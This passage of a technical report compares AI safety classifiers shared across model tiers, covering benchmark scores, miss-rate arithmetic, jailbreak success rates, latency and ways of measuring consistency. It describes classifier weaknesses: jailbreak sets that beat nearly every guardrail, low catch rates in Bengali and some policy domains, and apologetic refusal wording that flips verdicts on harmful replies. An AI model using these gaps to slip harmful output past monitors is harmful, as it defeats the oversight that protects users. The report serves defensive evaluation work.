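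This flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b model. This scoring understates how accurate the models are on each policy. If there were five policies and a model got each one right 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with instructions and examples, did not match a smaller classifier with constitutional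 training.

Other classifiers accept custom rules to varying degrees. In *OwlSight*'s (2026) comparison, researchers could insert their own criteria into gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and, as a custom category, Llama Guard 4, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard kept its fixed list of categories. *LPG* (2026) lists a smaller ShieldGemma model among the classifiers that cannot adapt to new policies. The two papers may be describing different things, since a classifier can accept a policy as input without the policy having much effect on its decisions.

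*SingGuard* (2026) tests whether a classifier's verdicts change when its rules change. The most accurate version of its own classifier was right 72% of the time when the new policy permitted something that was forbidden by default. When the policy newly forbade something, the classifier was right only 57% of the time, so it let through 43% of the newly banned content. An untuned model, Qwen3-VL-8B, let through 62%. A developer who adds a prohibition therefore has to test whether the classifier enforces it.

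Training a classifier on many different policies helps it catch violations. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports results on DynaBench, where each example comes with an average of 13.8 rules. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 2% of violations, while DynaGuard-8B, which learned to apply rules supplied by the user, caught 69%. Feng, Ding and colleagues also trained their own classifier for AI agents. Some of their training examples keep the agent's actions the same and change the policy, which changes the correct verdict, while others keep the policy and change the actions. The classifier writes a short explanation and lists the rules that the agent broke.

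The gains carried over only partly to other people's policies. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard was right on 89% of its own test set and 72% of DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, whose developers also made DynaBench, was right on 80% of DynaBench and 64% of AdaGuard's set. A company with its own unusual rules can expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

### Many labels in one pass

Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard generate their verdicts one token at a time, as a chatbot writes a reply. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a wasteful way to choose from a short list of labels. Their model, GLiGuard, is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and returns scores, and it has only 0.3 billion parameters.

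GLiGuard's input lists the possible answers first and the text to be checked last. Each task has a marker and a name, such as "prompt safety classification", followed by its labels, each with its own marker. Because GLiGuard is an encoder, every position in the input can draw on every other, so the model processes the labels and the text in light of each other. After a single pass, a small network turns the model's internal state at each label's marker into a number. For a task with one right answer, such as safe or unsafe, GLiGuard converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the label with the highest. For a task where several labels can apply, it gives each label a separate probability and selects every label that scores at least 0.5.

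GLiGuard performs four tasks: it judges whether a text is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm are present, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. Fixed rules then combine the answers. If the safety task labels a prompt safe but the harm task detects a weapons category, the prompt counts as unsafe. A reply classified as a refusal counts as safe, which prevents a false alarm when a model repeats dangerous words while declining. Zaratiana and colleagues got the best average results by combining the safety and harm tasks and leaving the jailbreak task out of the verdict.

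GLiGuard takes its labels as part of the input, and the main attraction of this design is speed. It is less flexible than a classifier that reads a policy at run time. A developer can choose among the tasks and labels that GLiGuard learned in training, but Zaratiana and colleagues do not claim that it can apply new rules. The harm and jailbreak labels in its training data came from the language model GPT-4.1, so they probably contain some of that model's errors.

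### How accurate current classifiers are

The table shows results from *HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, which compares open input classifiers on seven sets of prompts. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine precision (the share of blocked prompts that are forbidden) and recall (the share of forbidden prompts that the classifier blocks, or one minus the miss rate). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

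| Classifier | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 80.5 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 81.0 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6B | 66.5 | 65.1 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 72.1 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 68.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
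| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8B | 83.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4B | 87.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

Size explains very little of the difference in scores. The largest classifier has the lowest average, and Qwen3Guard gains only 1.5 points with 13 times as many parameters. GLiGuard is not in the table, but Zaratiana and colleagues tested it on five of the same seven sets, where it averaged 87.7. On those five, Llama Guard 4 averaged 82.5, PolyGuard-Qwen 89.4 and the smaller HaloGuard 93.2. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 80 on ToxicChat and 83 on OpenAI's own moderation set, which would put it just behind HaloGuard on both, although the test conditions differed.

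F1 also depends on how much of a test set is harmful. According to Artificial Analysis, only about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful prompts and blocked 5% of harmless ones would score about 70 on such a set and 92 on one that was half harmful. Two of the seven sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 on them. Most of the classifiers score above 97 on both, which raises their averages without showing whether they wrongly block harmless requests. The two error rates are more useful for judging that. HaloGuard's smaller model has a miss rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%.

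The test setup can also change the scores. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page lists version 3 with an F1 of 84 on the OpenAI Moderation set and 83 on WildGuard's data, about ten points above the table's figures for version 4. But in its own tests, Meta found version 4 roughly equal to or better than version 3.

A classifier can score low because it follows a different policy from the people who labeled the test. For example, ToxicChat's labels cover toxic language and jailbreak attempts, but Llama Guard's list has no category for swearing or jailbreaks. Meta declined to publish comparisons with competing classifiers for this reason. HaloGuard's lead may partly reflect a policy closer to the test labels, because its developers modeled some of its training prompts on the published training sets of benchmarks.

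HaloGuard's developers also reviewed 1,420 of its errors and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them, and in 77% of those where HaloGuard had apparently missed a harmful prompt. They judged the labels by their own constitution, so some of the "wrong" labels only reflect a difference between the benchmark's policy and theirs. A developer choosing a shared classifier would therefore learn more from testing it on a few hundred real requests, labeled under the developer's own policy, than from a difference of a few points in this table.

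## How much of the difference between tiers does a shared classifier remove?

An accurate classifier can remove most of the difference in how often tiers give harmful replies, but almost none of the difference in how often they refuse harmless requests. It can stop a harmful reply from a lax tier, but it can only add refusals, so it cannot make an overcautious tier answer.

### The arithmetic of the gap

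Suppose a tier with no classifier gives harmful replies to a share c of forbidden requests, and the classifier misses a share m of forbidden requests. Once the classifier is added, a harmful reply reaches the user only when both the model and the classifier fail. If the two failures are independent, that happens for a share m × c of forbidden requests.

Let f be the share of harmless requests that the tier refuses, and g the classifier's false positive rate. The user gets no answer if either the tier or the classifier rejects the request. Adding f and g double-counts the requests that both reject, so the total share rejected is f + g − fg.

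With invented rates for two tiers, the formulas give these results:

| | Small tier | Large tier | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, no classifier | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Harmful replies, m = 10% | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, no classifier | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, g = 0.5% | 8.46% | 2.49% | 5.97 points | 3.4 |

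The classifier multiplies the number of harmful replies from each tier by m, so the gap shrinks tenfold while the ratio stays at three to one. Out of a million forbidden requests, the small tier would still give 30,000 harmful replies and the large tier 10,000, so someone seeking harmful help would still be more likely to get it from the small tier. The classifier also preserves larger ratios. Lee and colleagues' smallest and largest Qwen3 models gave harmful replies to 66% and 4% of the StrongReject prompts, and this classifier would reduce those rates to 6.6% and 0.4%.

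If the classifier blocks a fraction g of harmless requests, it multiplies the gap between tiers on those requests by 1 − g, so it would have to block half of them to halve the gap. A tier that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process will keep refusing whatever classifier the developer adds, so the developer has to change the tier itself to fix that.

A miss rate of 10% is realistic for a good open classifier, but it can come with many false positives. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on replies from reasoning models. The most accurate on final replies, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of harmful replies and blocked 14.8% of harmless ones.

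The same reasoning applies to individual requests. When an input classifier blocks a prompt, every tier returns the same result, so tiers can disagree only about prompts the classifier lets through. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could have disagreed on 3% to 35% of harmful coding requests. A classifier that missed 10% of harmful requests, independently of whether the models disagreed, would reduce that range to between 0.3% and 3.5%. It would remove almost none of the disagreement on harmless requests.

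Independence is a convenient assumption, and often a wrong one. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that see the same input. In the notation used here, it is:

Harmful replies = mc + ρ√(m(1 − m)c(1 − c))

The extra term contains ρ, the correlation between the two kinds of failure. ρ is positive when the requests that the tier wrongly answers also tend to get past the classifier. With ρ = 0.3 for both tiers in the example, harmful replies fall to 7.1% and 3.7% instead of 3% and 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that, in every comparison precise enough to detect a difference, more attacks got through than the safeguards' separate results implied.

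If an input classifier lets through a share m of forbidden prompts, no tier can give harmful replies to more than that share, so the gap between two tiers cannot exceed m, whatever the correlation.

### The same guardrails on two models

The most direct test comes from Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, their term for checks outside a model's own training. They put the same guardrails on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, and attacked each combination with nine sets of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if it scored 5. The table gives the average attack success rate over the nine sets for some of the guardrails:

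| Guardrail | What it reads | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.7% | 62.3% | 38.6 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 22.7% | 50.6% | 27.9 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and reply | 22.5% | 50.3% | 27.8 |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% | 4.2 |
| WildGuard | Prompt and reply | 15.8% | 22.5% | 6.7 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 2.1 |
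| GuardReasoner | Prompt and reply | 14.1% | 19.2% | 5.1 |
| GradientCuff | Model internals | 14.8% | 41.1% | 26.3 |
| GradSafe | Model internals | 22.4% | 63.9% | 41.5 |

(The paper prints 64.9% as the average for Vicuna without a guardrail, but its nine rates average 62.3%.)

How much of the gap disappears depends on the classifier. The original Llama Guard, from 2023, removed just over a quarter of the gap when it read prompts. WildGuard removed 89%. GuardReasoner removed 95%, but it adds more delay because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

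These averages make the two models look more alike than they are. Attacks from one of the nine sets defeated almost every guardrail. They still succeeded between 92% and 96% of the time on both models when WildGuard or GuardReasoner checked prompts. This adds about ten points to every average but very little to the gap between the models. Without that set, the success rates with no guardrail are 15.2% for Llama-3 and 58.1% for Vicuna. WildGuard reduces them to 4.1% and 9.3%, so attacks still succeed more than twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama-3. GuardReasoner reduces them to 3.7% and 5.8%.

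Unlike the other guardrails in the table, GradSafe and GradientCuff compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the model's weights or input would change its output, and look for patterns typical of harmful prompts. The gradients come from the guarded model, so the same method can give different verdicts on different models. On the same 1,000 prompts, GradSafe let through 60% when it guarded Llama-3 and 99% when it guarded Vicuna. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training. Such a guardrail gives the least protection to the tier that needs it most, and using it on every tier does not amount to sharing one classifier.

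The gap was slightly larger with GradSafe than with no guardrail. This is probably weak evidence about GradSafe, because some of the attacks adapt to the system they target and their success varies from run to run.

### Which failures the classifier catches

If misses were independent of model failures, the ratio between the two models would stay the same behind any classifier. In this test it fell, from 3.8 with no guardrail to 2.3 with WildGuard and 1.6 with GuardReasoner (leaving out the set that beat everything). The 1,000 identical prompts, which came from a public collection of jailbreaks, help to explain why. Llama Guard let through 563 of them:

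| | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies with no classifier | 78 | 474 |
| Harmful replies expected behind Llama Guard if misses were independent | 44 | 267 |
| Harmful replies observed behind Llama Guard | 62 | 194 |
| Share of the model's failures that Llama Guard let through | 79% | 41% |

Llama Guard let through 56% of the prompts overall, but 79% of those that got past Llama-3 and only 41% of those that got past Vicuna. The rates likely differ because Vicuna answered many obviously harmful requests, which even a weak classifier recognizes. The few prompts that got past Llama-3's training were probably harder to recognize. Llama Guard and Llama-3 also both come from Meta, so they may miss some of the same harmful prompts.

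WildGuard shows the same pattern with smaller numbers. It let through 33 of the 1,000 prompts, and Llama-3 replied harmfully to 4 of them and Vicuna to 7. If the prompts WildGuard missed were independent of the prompts each model answered harmfully, the expected counts would be about 3 and 16.

In both cases, the classifier caught a larger share of the weaker model's failures, and a smaller share of the stronger model's, than its overall miss rate would suggest. This makes the tiers more consistent, but a developer who multiplies the best tier's failure rate by the classifier's average miss rate will overestimate that tier's safety.

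The overlap was much smaller in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which used 720 harmful prompts from two standard test sets. Without a classifier, the model answered 527 of them, or 73%. An input classifier blocked 698 of the 720, and the model answered 17 of the remaining 22, or 77%. That is close to the 73% expected if the classifier's blocks and the model's refusals were independent. With the classifier in place, the choice of model could change the share of harmful prompts answered by at most 3.1 percentage points, the difference between a tier that answered all 22 and one that answered none. The classifier also blocked 24 harmless prompts.

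### Languages and categories where the gap survives

A classifier with a low average miss rate can still catch almost nothing in some areas. In those areas the miss rate m is close to 1, and nearly the whole gap between tiers remains.

Wang and colleagues' test included 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, again identical for both models. With no classifier, Llama-3 gave 14 harmful replies and Vicuna about 80. The prompt classifiers had these effects:

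| Classifier | Bengali prompts let through | Harmful replies, Llama-3-8B | Harmful replies, Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 80 |
| Llama Guard | 95% | 14 | 79 |
| WildGuard | 80% | 14 | 59 |
| GuardReasoner | 35% | 9 | 18 |

WildGuard almost closed the gap between tiers on the collected jailbreaks, but in Bengali it left more than two-thirds of the gap and stopped none of Llama-3's 14 failures. GuardReasoner did much better, but it still missed 9 of the 14.

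GradientCuff blocked every Bengali prompt when it guarded Vicuna. The study's harmless prompts were in English, so this result doesn't show whether GradientCuff would also have blocked harmless Bengali prompts. A test in any language needs harmless prompts in that language.

Newer work suggests that translation affects small and large classifiers differently. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested classifiers that check the actions of AI agents. In those with 12 billion parameters or more, the only statistically significant effect of translation was to increase false positives. Translation significantly reduced the share of attacks caught only in classifiers with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper calls this a tendency, since several small classifiers also blocked too much. A developer who picks a small classifier to save money may therefore reopen the gap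 between tiers in some languages, while a larger classifier may block harmless requests in those languages on every tier.

In Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 classifiers scored higher on Chinese prompts and replies than on English ones. The Chinese and English prompts were not translations of each other, so the Chinese set may have been easier.

Categories of harm can differ even more than languages. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, took rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as platform guidelines, professional codes and laws. They had language models write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that did not, then tested 19 classifiers. The share of violations that Llama Guard 4 caught ranged from 3.4% to 75.9%. The table applies some of its results to the two invented tiers from before, which comply with 30% and 10% of forbidden requests, and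 assumes independent misses:

| Domain | Violations caught | Small tier | Large tier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 75.9% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 4.8 |
| Law | 65.8% | 10.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 |
| Code generation | 29.0% | 21.3% | 7.1% | 14.2 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 3.4% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 19.3 |

The tiers would look fairly consistent on security requests but very inconsistent on privacy requests. The GDPR figure is low partly because Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on its own list of hazards, not on European data protection rules. But a developer who uses the classifier to enforce a policy broader than that list will have the same problem. The weak areas also differ between classifiers. WildGuard caught 90.2% of the GDPR violations but 50.3% of those in code generation.

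### Tiers of one family

Llama-3-8B (2024) and Vicuna-13B (2023) come from different developers. Al Hasan and Biswas found refusal behavior more stable within model families than across them, so tiers of one current family probably start much less than 39 points apart.

A classifier may also remove a smaller share of the gap when the small tier has good safety training. If many of Vicuna's failures were on obviously harmful requests, they were easy for WildGuard and GuardReasoner to catch. A small tier with good safety training would refuse most of those requests itself. Its remaining failures would be on harder requests, which a classifier is also more likely to miss.

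Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter on the prompts and replies of two Llama 3 models, with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, when they were asked for help with cyberattacks. Violations fell by 50.4% for the larger model and 53.9% for the smaller. The classifier therefore multiplied the two violation rates by 0.50 and 0.46, close to the single multiplier assumed in the arithmetic. With a miss rate that high, about half of any gap between tiers remains.

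The same test shows how a classifier can bring tiers to a common level of over-refusal. The rate on borderline requests was negligible without Llama Guard, 2% when it checked only replies, and 10% when it checked prompts too. If two tiers both start near zero, f + g − fg is close to g for each, so they become about equally overcautious.

More recent tiers can start much closer together. In Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 without a classifier, the widest gap on harmful prompts was 2 points. An independent classifier with a 10% miss rate would reduce it to 0.2 points, but users would be unlikely to notice either gap. Over-refusal was below 0.6% for all three models. A classifier with a 0.5% false positive rate would leave the differences almost unchanged while nearly doubling the highest over-refusal rate. For tiers already this similar, consistency is a weak reason to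 add a classifier, though there may be other reasons.

### Why one classifier can treat tiers unequally

A classifier that reads replies has to judge different texts from different tiers, and it may judge some tiers' texts better than others.

In Wang and colleagues' test, both classifiers missed a larger share of harmful replies from Llama-3, the safer model, than from Vicuna. Both models received the same 1,000 prompts. The version of WildGuard that reads the exchange missed 20 of Llama-3's 78 harmful replies (26%) and 66 of Vicuna's 474 (14%). GuardReasoner missed 29% of Llama-3's and 11% of Vicuna's. The Llama-3 percentages rest on only about 20 missed replies, but the results for prompts show the same pattern.

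In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran nine classifiers on ten models' replies to jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60.0 on replies by Llama 2 to 91.2 on replies by Starling. WildGuard's ranged from 80.0 to 94.5, and that of one version of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard ranged from 31.2 to 89.3.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to training data. NVIDIA trained Aegis-Guard on replies from Mistral, and Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from Llama models. WildGuard's training replies came from a wider range of models, and its scores varied less. The explanation fits Aegis-Guard, which scored best on replies by Zephyr, a model made from Mistral. It fits Llama Guard poorly, because the first and third versions scored lowest on replies by Llama 2, even though their training replies came from the Llama family.

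Part of the spread may come from how F1 is calculated. Eight of the nine classifiers had their lowest score on Llama 2, a model known for refusing often. If few of its replies were harmful, even a modest number of false positives would lower F1, although the classifier would be no worse at recognizing harm. Separate miss rates and false positive rates for each model would show whether this explains the low scores, but the paper's comparison gives only F1 and calibration error.

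Calibration matters because a shared threshold assumes that a score means the same thing for every tier. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure how far a classifier departs from this, Liu and colleagues sort its verdicts into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

Error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

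Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in group k, N is the total number of verdicts, and the last term is the gap between the classifier's accuracy and its average confidence in that group. If every verdict had 95% confidence and 70% were right, the error would be 25 percentage points.

WildGuard's error was 9 points on replies by Qwen and 37 on replies by Koala. Llama Guard 3's was 17 and 37. A developer who set a single threshold of 0.9 for both Qwen and Koala would therefore get different error rates for each. Most verdicts from these classifiers also had a confidence above 90%, whether right or wrong, so moving the threshold would help little. Rescaling the scores reduced Llama Guard 3's average error on replies slightly, from 24 points to 22.

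Newer classifiers appear to be more even. Wu and colleagues compared F1 scores on replies from two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a small Gemma 4 model and a version of each that somebody had edited to suppress its refusals. These are some of the scores on final replies:

| Classifier | Year | Qwen3 replies | Gemma 4 replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
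| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 2023 | 31.1 | 40.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 2024 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 8.6 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 2024 | 62.0 | 51.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 0.1 |
| NemotronGuard (8B) | 2025 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 2025 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 2025 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 0.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 2026 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 1.7 |

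For most of the classifiers from 2025 and 2026, scores differ by less than two points between Qwen3 and Gemma. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard from a Qwen3 model, yet it did equally well on both families, so sharing a family with the guarded model made no noticeable difference. This is encouraging for tiers, which should resemble each other more than Qwen3 resembles Gemma. However, Llama Guard 4 scored evenly across the two families but poorly on both.

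Some products display a reasoning model's chain of thought as well as its reply. Wu and colleagues found chains of thought harder to judge, with the 18 classifiers averaging an F1 of 66.3 on them, compared with 70.5 on final replies and 75.8 on prompts. WildGuard scored 55.7 on Qwen3's chains of thought and 66.8 on Gemma's, a much wider gap than on the two models' final replies. A tier that shows its reasoning therefore gives the classifier more text to check, and the added text is harder to judge.

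Some classifiers base their verdicts almost entirely on the prompt rather than the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space, which cannot be harmful, and ran Llama Guard 3 on them. The average probability it assigned to the blank reply being safe was 63% when the prompt was harmless and only 16% when the prompt was harmful. Relying on the prompt makes verdicts more uniform across tiers, because every tier receives the same prompt. But it also penalizes a tier that handles a dangerous question well. If the large tier answers a question about overdoses with sound safety advice and the small tier gives harmful details, the classifier may block both.

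### Refusal wording that looks safe

A reply can begin with an apology and a refusal but then provide the requested help. Several classifiers tend to label such replies harmless because of the apology.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found the likely cause in the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Half of them (10,651) are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In GuardReasoner's training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A classifier can do well on such data by learning that refusal wording means safety, without checking what else the reply contains.

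To measure the effect, Feng, Zang and colleagues added refusal sentences to 282 harmful replies without changing the harmful content. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a correct verdict to "harmless", and repeated the test with three neutral sentences:

| Classifier | Verdicts changed by refusal wording | Verdicts changed by neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 0.7% |
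| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two Nemotron classifiers were trained on the Aegis2 dataset, whose makers had added 5,200 safe replies of other kinds, such as explanations of a danger or offers of different help. Refusal wording affected these classifiers barely more than neutral wording did. Smaller classifiers were generally more vulnerable than larger ones in the same family, by 6 to 7 points on average across three families.

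This could make a shared classifier work better on one tier than another. Suppose a developer has trained the large tier heavily to refuse, and its harmful replies often begin with an apology, while the small tier's simply answer. WildGuard would then miss more of the large tier's harmful replies. The same effect might contribute to the difference between Llama-3 and Vicuna above, though Wang and colleagues did not record how many harmful replies contained refusals. A developer can check for it by searching each tier's harmful replies for refusal wording.

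The problem can be at least partly fixed without retraining the classifier. Feng, Zang and colleagues identified a small set of internal components that carried the association and suppressed them. Across seven classifiers, this cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely affected the ability to recognize real refusals.

### How to measure consistency

To find out whether a classifier has made model tiers consistent, a developer should send the same prompts to every tier with and without the classifier. The prompts should include both forbidden and harmless requests in each language and category that matters to the product, labeled according to the developer's own policy.

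It helps to record where each request stopped. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* sorts results into four outcomes: the classifier blocked the prompt, the model refused, the classifier blocked the reply, or the user got an answer. If two tiers have the same overall refusal rate but a different mix of these outcomes, a change to the classifier will affect them differently.

The shared classifier should not be used to judge which answers are harmful, because every harmful reply it missed would then count as safe, and its measured miss rate would be zero. Simple keyword searches for refusals also make mistakes. In the Jev test, one counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

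The next step is to compare tiers prompt by prompt, as in this invented count for 1,000 harmless prompts:

| | Large tier answers | Large tier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Small tier answers | 920 | 30 |
| Small tier refuses | 40 | 10 |

The small tier refuses 5% of the 1,000 prompts and the large tier 4%, but they disagree on 70 prompts. The small tier alone refuses 40, the large tier alone refuses 30, and both refuse only 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the two disagreement counts. The test statistic is (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30), or about 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The developer would find no reliable difference in refusal rates, even though switching tiers would change the result on 7% of prompts.

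Some of that disagreement is chance, because the same tier can make different decisions on the same prompt from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters repeatedly with different random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). Each model's decisions were highly unstable on between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts. If decisions on 10% of prompts were coin flips, two runs of one tier would disagree on 5% of all prompts. A developer should therefore run each tier several times and compare disagreement between tiers with disagreement within each tier. In the example, 7% disagreement between tiers would be barely above the 5% expected within one tier.

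Results for harmful and harmless prompts have to stay separate, because models with similar overall accuracy can make different errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a range of language models the same set of harmful and harmless items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, and asked them to flag the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were almost equally accurate, at 86.4% and 85.6%. But Qwen flagged 18.6% of harmless items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%.

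Agreement between tiers means little without the miss rate and false positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every prompt would make the tiers agree perfectly while making the product useless. Agreement is also high whenever refusals are rare. Two tiers that each refuse 1% of harmless prompts will agree on at least 98% of them, even if they never refuse the same one.

The test set has to be large enough to detect the small gaps that a good classifier leaves between tiers. Hu found that about 100 items per benchmark were enough to rank models and to tell which kind of error each one made more often, but those differences were large. If two tiers' true rates of harmful replies are 3% and 1%, a test with 200 forbidden prompts per tier measures the 2-point gap with a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to distinguish the gap from zero. With 1,000 prompts per tier,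 the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

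## How much delay and computing does the classifier add?

The delay a shared classifier adds depends mostly on when the check runs, and can range from unnoticeable to the time the model takes to write the entire reply. The computing it needs ranges from about 1% of what a large model uses to more than 100% of what a small one uses. More computing doesn't necessarily mean more delay. A check that runs alongside the model uses extra processors but may not delay the reply, while a check that holds back the whole reply can use very little computing and still leave the screen empty for ten seconds.

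### When the check runs

Users notice the time to first token, which is the delay before the first piece of the reply appears. *ADTGuard* (2026), which tests a safeguard for streamed replies, gives a realistic baseline. With a 1,000-token prompt and no safeguard, the model produced its first token after 104 milliseconds (ms) and another about every 19 ms, so a 512-token reply took 9.6 seconds. The table adds a hypothetical classifier that takes 40 ms per verdict, except in the last row, which gives ADTGuard's measured time.

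| Arrangement | First text appears after | What the user has seen if the classifier blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0.10 s | |
| Input check, then generation | 0.14 s | Nothing |
| Input check alongside generation | 0.10 s | Nothing |
| Output check on the whole reply | 9.7 s | Nothing |
| Output check on each 25-token sentence | 0.6 s | Earlier sentences |
| Output check on each token | 0.13 s | Every token before the stop |

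An input check that runs before the guarded model adds its full 40 ms to every request, but the model doesn't run at all on blocked prompts.

Running the 40 ms check in parallel adds no delay, because the model needs 104 ms to read the prompt anyway. The product only has to hold back the first token until the check finishes. If the classifier took half a second, the product could either wait for the result or show about 22 tokens before it arrived. Short prompts leave less time for the check. With a 128-token prompt, ADTGuard's unguarded model started replying after 25 ms, so a 40 ms check would delay the reply by 15 ms.

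Holding back the whole reply until the classifier has checked it is the safest way to handle output, but also the slowest. A user who could have started reading after a tenth of a second has to wait almost ten seconds.

Checking the response in pieces is a compromise. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the product collects tokens in a buffer until they form a sentence. The classifier then checks everything written so far while the model writes the next sentence, and users see only sentences that have passed. Larger pieces make users wait longer for the first text. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software checks 200 tokens at a time by default, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026). At the speeds above, the first text would appear after about 3.9 seconds.

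Checking a reply in smaller pieces requires more checks. A 512-token reply needs 21 checks if each piece has up to 25 tokens. If the classifier reprocessed a 1,000-token prompt and the reply so far at every check, it would process about 27,000 tokens to judge an exchange of 1,512 tokens. Classifiers avoid this by storing their intermediate results (caching) and processing only the new tokens.

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If 21 checks each independently flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, 10% of harmless replies would fail at least one. Yu and colleagues ran classifiers on growing portions of replies that included the model's reasoning. The standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, built to judge complete texts, flagged 45% of safe replies at some point, while a version designed for streaming flagged 13%. A developer who wants to check replies earlier therefore needs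 a classifier trained on partial replies. One such classifier, SentGuard, caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences while flagging 7.4% of safe ones.

### Keeping pace with the model

A classifier that scores every token has to work as fast as the model writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this with a ratio:

ρ = time per classifier decision / time per token from the model

If ρ is below 1, the classifier checks each token before the next one is due, so the product can stop the reply in time. If ρ is above 1, a product that shows only checked text has to slow the reply to the classifier's speed.

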